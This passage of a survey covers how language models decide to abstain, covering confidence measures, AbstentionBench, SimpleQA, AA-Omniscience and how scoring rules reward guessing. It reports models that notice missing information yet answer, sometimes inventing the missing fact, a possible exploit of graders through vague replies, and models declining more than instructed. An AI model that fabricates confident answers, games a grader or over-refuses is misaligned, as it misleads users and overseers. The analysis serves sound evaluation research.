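|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail would not help | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
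| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | The vet prescribed 5 mg per kg. How much do I give my dog? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | When did the war end? |

(The dosage example is adapted from theirs, and the one about the war appears in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026). The others are invented.)

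A gap in the model's knowledge is a different problem, because the question can be answered as asked but this particular model would get it wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* treats the two separately, as perspectives on the question and on the model. When testing abstention, a tester can label the dosage question "should abstain" for every model, since none of them can know the dog's weight. No single label works for a knowledge gap, because one model should answer a question that another should decline. The remedies also differ, since a better-informed expert can fill a knowledge gap but would still need the owner to supply the dog's weight.

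### Four sources of a confidence score

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues describe a method called P(True). A model is given a question and a proposed answer, and labels the answer true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence score. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the right prompt could get a model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and these estimates were better calibrated in larger models.

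The first is token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads off the probability the model gives to each option's number. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on factual questions with four options. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the model's scores by 4.1 before applying softmax, a correction called temperature scaling. They chose the divisor using 1,000 separate questions. If only two options are in contention and one scores 4.1 points higher, the correction lowers its probability from 98% to 73%. The corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time.

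Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence when the answer is free text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens at 95% each give only about 60%, and the probability of an answer is further divided among the different ways of wording it. Some companies don't provide token probabilities at all. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, had no access to them for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

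Any model can be asked to state its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it rate its confidence using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models they analysed, these labels were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies that found stated confidence limited and slow to carry over to new tasks. They also cite one in which extra training improved it.

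Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the replies, and measure how often they agree. For free text, a person or, more usually, a second model has to group replies that mean the same thing. The share in the largest group is the confidence score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a version with ten samples, which takes about ten times as much compute as a single reply and still gives only a coarse estimate. If a model would give its most common answer 70% of the time, the share in ten samples is typically off by around 14 percentage points. The method works best when a model's guesses vary on questions it can't answer. If every sample contains the same misconception or relies on the same false premise, the score is high even though the answers are wrong.

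The last source is the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a question. To build a probe, researchers record the activations at one point, such as just before the answer, and fit a simple formula that predicts confidence or correctness from them. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their probe explained 58% of the variation in the model's token-based confidence and 39% in its stated confidence. But the probe separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for token-based confidence.

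Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, raise practical objections to probes that detect faulty questions. Training a probe requires examples of such questions, and developers can't foresee every way users will phrase them. It is also hard to tell what a probe is reacting to, and outsiders can't use one on a model whose activations are private.

### AbstentionBench

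Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether models decline questions that have no direct answer. They kept 17 of 82 shortlisted datasets and made three more by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems, for a total of more than 35,000 questions. The datasets include answerable questions, which show whether a model declines too often, although one of the paper's captions describes the 35,000 as unanswerable. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a reimplementation in a public collection of AI tests, has 39,558 questions of both kinds.

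The researchers counted a reply as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for clarification, included a clear caveat or pointed out that the question was faulty. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify every reply, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Random mistakes would make differences between models look smaller. For example, if the classifier got 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies wrong, a true gap of 24 percentage points would look like 18. Mistakes that depended on a model's style would be more serious, because they could create a gap where there was none.

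The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. Models that answered more questions correctly were not reliably better at abstaining.

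Scoring by recall alone would reward a model that declined every question. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because they found that precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, was generally high. However, in the run reported by Inspect Evals, which used a subset of about 2,100 questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 66% and a precision of 54%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

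More surprisingly, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long series of steps before answering. The two tested were DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also fell in maths and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

Two further tests support the result. The first used Tülu 3, a series of open models with a saved copy from each stage of training. Recall improved on most kinds of question during the early stages, but fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The second varied how much the model s1.1 could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed about the same on one maths set and got worse on another. The same experiment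 with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, because it favours definite answers, like an exam with no penalty for guessing. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were left out of the final answer, and in some cases the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without much loss of precision.

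### Reasoning and abstention in 2026

The finding has held up in the 2026 tests that could check it, although they don't cover the largest current models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models were given school maths problems with a missing number and a sample from AbstentionBench, and were told that information might be missing. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the ordinary models did better. The researchers attribute this reversal to reasoning training. But the gap between answering and abstaining would also widen if that training only improved the answers, so its size overstates the harm to abstention.

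Models seem to notice when information is missing, but many answer anyway. When Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences in which a reasoning model discussed missing information, they found that it had identified the gap within about the first quarter of its reasoning, and that the rest was often redundant. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed. The comparison favours the people, though, because the researchers scored their abstention on a choice between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to decline in their own words.

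The closest test of commercial models is on planning for robots. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired pictures of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as a request for a rubber duck when there isn't one. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, models abstained less when they used more reasoning effort, and their size made little difference. Because this test varied the amount of reasoning rather than the training, it is closer to the s1.1 experiment than to the comparison of paired models.

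Of the six models in the main comparison, the best abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. Models did worst when several objects fitted the description, abstaining on 2.6% of those instructions. Some of these cases are debatable, because a person who asks for "the wooden block" may be happy with any of the blocks. Every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

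Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than model size. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, telling the model explicitly that it could abstain raised the abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini, and from 18.2% to 90.8% for a Gemini model designed for robots. Much of the low score was therefore due to a prompt that didn't present abstention as an option. Training can also matter more than size. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to abstain. On questions with unknown answers, it had a better combined score for recall and precision than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

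The most recent models appear in a test of specialist knowledge. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. They asked each question with the right answer present and again with a wrong one in its place. Results for four of the eight models were:

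| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

(The last column is an estimate that follows from other rates the researchers report.)

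Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a false one, because a right answer was available. But a model that doesn't know an obscure finding about the Arctic should decline, and the last column suggests that Astra declined mostly because it didn't know the answer. It answered far fewer questions than Sol and was right much more often when it did. If one mark were deducted for each mistake, Astra would score about 31 per 100 questions and Sol about 15.

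Astra chose a wrong option on about 3% of questions when the right answer was among the options, and on 26% when it was missing. So on roughly a quarter of the questions, it could pick out the right answer but chose a wrong one when that answer was removed. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of them.

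No experts checked the Arctic questions, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. Because all eight models ran at high reasoning effort, the test can't show whether reasoning made them better or worse at abstaining. But the large differences between them show that a current model can run at high reasoning effort and still abstain often.

### Whether confidence drives the decision

These tests measure how often models abstain, but not whether abstaining depends on their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues investigated that in four phases. They first had each model answer 1,000 four-option questions, with no way to abstain, and recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did.

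GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, but the shift between the two was gradual.

The results for GPT-4o were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answers |
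|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| Option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

By abstaining, GPT-4o gave up more right answers than wrong ones. Under the exam rule, abstaining would raise its score only if each mistake lost more than about 1.5 marks. Choosing which questions to decline by recorded confidence could have worked much better. If the confidence scores' AUROC of 0.90 holds for these questions and the scores follow bell curves, declining the same number of questions, starting with the least confident, would have left answers that were about 94% right. GPT-4o therefore made poor use of its output probabilities when deciding which questions to decline.

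In the third phase, the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model was much more confident in its answer than in abstaining, and 25 on which the difference was small. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a direction for "high confidence". They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, subtracting the direction raised abstention to 66.5%, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0%.

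Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence causes abstention. The intervention shows that something in these activations controls the decision, but it is less clear that this is confidence in being right. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how strongly the model favoured the abstention option, so the pattern may include a general tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so that movement is almost the same as the decision it is meant to explain. The link between the first two phases avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before they introduced the abstention option, but it is only a correlation.

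In Gemma, the confidence signal also predicted accuracy only weakly, so abstaining based on it meant declining many questions the model could have answered correctly. When the intervention raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy among the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In the last phase, models were prompted to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it declined half the time. This may not be a fault, because the prompt described declining as a request for advice from an "oracle" model. That amounts to deferring to a perfect expert without penalty, and the best deferral rule would then always defer.

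The wording of the prompt could determine whether a model acted on its confidence at all. With the threshold prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time even when the second-phase prompt urged caution. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models or free-text answers.

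A developer who has a usable signal can set a rule for when to stop the model instead of leaving that decision to the model. Xie and colleagues monitor the written reasoning for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stop the model when they become too frequent. The system can then say that it doesn't know or ask the user for the missing information. The researchers chose the phrases by comparing models' reasoning on sound and faulty versions of school maths problems. A developer who uses their list needs no further examples of faulty questions and no access to the model beyond its written reasoning. To set the limit, the developer runs the model on sound problems and records the highest frequency reached in each. With 99 problems and a 5% tolerance for false alarms, the limit is the 95th-lowest of these values. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the 5% holds only if the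 sound questions that users ask resemble those in the sample. There is no guarantee about how many faulty questions the rule will catch.

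## Scoring language models so that guessing does not pay (from 2024)

Whether developers use confidence scores and stopping rules depends partly on how their tests mark the reply "I don't know". SimpleQA, a test OpenAI released in 2024, puts that reply in its own category. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

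Each question has a single answer, and the researchers kept a question only if two people had independently given the same answer. They also required at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, to be wrong, so models make more errors on SimpleQA than they would on an ordinary mix of questions. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. The researchers used the disagreements to estimate that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because they had two right answers.

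### SimpleQA's three grades

A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. To summarize the three grades in one number, Wei and colleagues suggest the F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with its share of right answers among those it attempts. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n questions not attempted,

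F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

The F-score still encourages guessing, because a guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give. If c is the number of correct answers, D is the F-score's denominator and p is the chance of being right, attempting one more question changes the score on average from 2c/D to 2(c + p)/(D + 1). The new score is higher whenever p is above c/D, which is half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from any guess it was more than about 19% sure of.

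They propose instead the exam rule described earlier, which penalizes each wrong answer. Four of their results from 2024 show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, which is the score when the penalty is 1.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
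| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

Accuracy and the F-score rank the four models in the same order. On the net score, GPT-4o drops from second place to last, behind a model that got one question in twenty right. All four models have negative net scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

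SimpleQA has three grades, but developers often report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. They also compare two small OpenAI models on the test to show what accuracy leaves out. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI during the study. The last three columns of the table below give the score per 100 questions for different penalties L.

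| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | L = 0 (accuracy) | L = 1 (net score) | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.08 of a mark per error reverses the ranking, so o4-mini is preferable only if errors are considered almost harmless.

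The researchers also ran both models with an instruction to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction. So in the first test GPT-5-mini had held back guesses rather than known less than o4-mini. It had good reason to hold them back, because answering another 61.7% of the questions added only 5.8 percentage points of right answers. If its other answers stayed much the same, about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

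### Why models learn to guess

In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, gives an example involving Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

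Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. The model can be used to sort them by accepting every statement whose probability under the model is above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting. The bound is slightly lower if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated or if there are few possible false statements for each true one.

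A sorter can learn spelling because it follows patterns, so the model rarely makes spelling mistakes. But if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For facts like these, the researchers prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from an estimate by Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. With 100 million training examples and a well-calibrated model, the exact bound is only about two percentage points below 20%.

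These results assume error-free training text, so a model trained on real text should make more errors. But they apply only to a model fresh from pretraining, which developers then train further and could teach to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the guessing that remains. Tests that don't penalize wrong answers reward guessing, so a method that makes a model decline more often will usually lower its score, which gives developers a reason to drop the method.

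To find out how common such tests are, the researchers reviewed ten of the tests that four popular leaderboards used in June 2025. These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are sets of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a reply that admits ignorance could score lower than a partly invented one. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even in mathematics.

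The review covered only ten tests, chosen for popularity, and not every test rewards guessing. The researchers mention one on social bias, in which the right answer to many questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. The review still supports the claim that the best-known scores rewarded guessing, but it is weaker evidence about how strongly developers respond to those scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though leaving 63% of SimpleQA unanswered lowered its accuracy, so benchmark accuracy can't be the only influence on how often a model guesses.

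### Stating the penalty

Some exams have long discouraged guessing by penalizing wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing that testers state the penalty in the question (an "open rubric"), and that they do so in well-known tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, which leaderboards tend to leave out.

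A hidden penalty makes comparisons arbitrary. Imagine two models with the same knowledge and equally good confidence scores. One answers when it is at least 50% sure and the other when it is at least 80% sure. The first will score higher if the hidden penalty is 1, and the second if it is 4, although neither is the better model. When the question states the penalty, the same policy is best at every level: work out the break-even confidence and answer only above it. A tester can then vary the penalty and see whether the model adjusts. (The preprint, which many people have read, gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

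A penalty of 0 is also an open rubric if the question tells the model to make its best guess. Accuracy then measures how much a model knows, without marking down one that normally declines when unsure. This happened when the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. They used all the SimpleQA questions and four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in February 2026. The safeguard was a consistency check:

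1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Each entry below gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rubric hidden, L = 0 | Rubric hidden, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
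| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. For GPT-5, going by the first two columns, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the seven-point drop in right answers but not the thirty-point drop in wrong ones.

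With stated rubrics, the check improved every score. However, the third column tests a different safeguard. The penalty there was 0, and a system told to guess shouldn't abstain, so the researchers replaced the third step with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The one- or two-point gains in that column therefore come from having a second attempt.

The second column shows that the check also improved every score when the penalty was hidden. Scoring with a penalty therefore rewards this safeguard whether or not the model is told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also made the models more careful without the check. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With the check, stating the penalty added only two to five points.

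Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from the instruction to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, and its gap with GPT-5 narrowed from twelve points to four. Much of the original gap arose because Claude declined to answer more often. The researchers warn that the table is not a ranking, since they used each model's default settings and did not equalize costs. The check is also expensive to run, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

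They also tried penalties of 3 and 9. All the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, both figures are 90%.

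Errors in the test could explain part of the shortfall at L = 9. If a model answered only questions on which it was 92% reliable, and errors in SimpleQA caused 3% of its right answers to be marked wrong, its measured accuracy would be about 89%. That is below the 90% threshold, so its score would be negative. Errors at this rate matter much less at L = 3, where the threshold is 75%. Scoring with high penalties therefore requires a more accurate answer key than measuring ordinary accuracy does.

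### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a larger test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without searching the web.

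The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't specify the penalty for an error, so the test falls between a closed rubric and an open one. Another language model marks each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partly correct" covers answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8.

The results page reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, ranges from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. The hallucination rate is

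incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Its denominator is the number of questions the model failed to get right, so it can be high for a model that makes few errors. Here are three invented models, each answering 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, seldom declines | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 82 |
| Knows less, often declines | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% | 23 |
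| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The first two models make almost the same number of mistakes, yet one has eight times the hallucination rate of the other. The rate also falls when a model declines to answer a question it would have got right, because this increases the denominator but not the number of errors. The rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test in early September 2026, at 1%. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. By definition, a 1% rate means that it abstained or gave a partial answer on nearly every question it did not get right.

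The specialist news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions.

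When the test appeared, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 36%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions rather than declining them, so its net score was about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to 33%.

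Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 soon after the launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models were above zero at the time. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Most of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1 came from knowledge. Opus was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%, while Fable was right on 67% and wrong on about 24%. Fable made fewer errors in total but had a higher hallucination rate. When it didn't get a question right, it had given a wrong answer about 73% of the time instead of declining, compared with about 49% for Opus.

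In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

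The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how the first and third models behaved:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. The two would tie if each wrong answer lost a little over half a mark, which makes the break-even confidence about 35%. Fable suits users who want an answer whenever it is more than about 35% likely to be right, and Carbon suits those who need more certainty. Carbon has the higher net score because that score uses a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than the 0% implied by accuracy, but not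 right for every use.

### Abstention inside a composite score

Many people see these results only as part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate), but doesn't use the net score. The index also gives 10% to a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which is scored only on correct answers.

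The company doesn't publish a break-even confidence for this combination, but the weights imply one. Let a be a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, and ignore partial answers. Out of N questions, take one that the model currently declines, and suppose it answers instead:

- A right answer raises accuracy by 1/N. It also raises the hallucination rate, by about H/(N(1 − a)), because the same number of errors is now divided by a smaller number of questions.
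- A wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the hallucination rate by 1/(N(1 − a)).

Accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected change in the index is therefore proportional to

p × (2 − H/(1 − a)) − (1 − p)/(1 − a).

This is positive when p is above

1/(2(1 − a) + 1 − H).

The threshold depends on the model's existing results, which no examiner would intend:

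| Model | Accuracy a | Hallucination rate H | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weak model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Invented strong model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.05 |

The index encourages the weak model to answer when it is 43% sure and the strong one to wait until it is 71% sure, even though a user's need for certainty doesn't depend on how many other questions a model can answer.

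A threshold above 1 means that no answer is certain enough to be worth giving. Suppose a model like Fable 5.1 gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10. The two components contribute 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points to the index. Answering one of the ten correctly would raise its hallucination rate from 22/32 to 22/31 and change the contribution to 6.90 + 1.45 = 8.35 points, so the extra correct answer would slightly lower the index. The published figures are rounded, so Fable's true threshold could be just below 1, but the incentive to answer would still be close to zero.

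Developers are unlikely to suppress right answers to gain a hundredth of a point, but a knowledgeable model with a high hallucination rate can gain much more by declining questions it would get wrong. If Fable 5.1 declined all such questions, its index score would rise by about 3.4 points, whereas ten more right answers per 100 questions would add only one point through accuracy. So the 5% weight is a stronger incentive than it looks, at least for a model that can tell which of its answers are wrong. The net score would be a steadier incentive because its threshold is 50% for every model.

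### Objections to penalized scoring

Users rarely tell an assistant how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. An open-rubric score measures how well a model adjusts to a stated penalty, and a model that does this well might still guess freely when no penalty is stated. Testers can reduce this problem by running the same questions with open and closed rubrics, as the researchers did with GPT-5-mini.

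The preprint suggests that a developer could state the threshold instead of the user, by putting it in the system message, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. A medical service could then ask for 90% confidence and a quiz game for none. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that the models of early 2026 would have followed such an instruction only loosely.

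A commercial objection is that people may prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor the developers of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tested this with users, so we don't know how strong the objection is. But readers' preferences are a poor guide to an answer's value if they can't tell that it is false. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers would score them lower, though the guidelines don't specify how large the penalty should be.

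Hedged answers are harder to deal with, because people often want something between an answer and a refusal. SimpleQA's grader accepts a hedged answer if it contains the right names and nothing false. A wrong name is marked incorrect even if the model adds "I'm not sure", so it loses as much as a confident error. The grader treats numbers differently. If a paper has 120,000 citations, "100k" is marked incorrect, but "around 100k" is marked as not attempted and avoids the penalty.

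Tests also differ in how they grade hedging. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions give an example of a reply that professes ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right, and count it as not attempted. SimpleQA's instructions count a similar list of possible answers as incorrect. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, uses a shorter version of the SimpleQA instructions that treats any reply "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. If wrong answers are penalized, a model could exploit such rules by being vague instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

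Kalai and colleagues call the three grades a "false trichotomy" but defend them as better than two. They would like tests to credit well-judged expressions of doubt, but note that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as when a model is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Three grades also can't reflect how serious an error is, or how many false statements a long biography contains.

Another option is to keep accuracy and report calibration error beside it, as Humanity's Last Exam does. Calibration error measures the quality of the confidence figure a model attaches to an answer it has already decided to give. A model that is always wrong can have zero calibration error, as the first section explained, while one that is always right but reports 0% confidence never hallucinates yet has the worst possible calibration error. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it would be better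 to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from people who disregard low-confidence warnings.

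## Training language models to abstain (from 2025)

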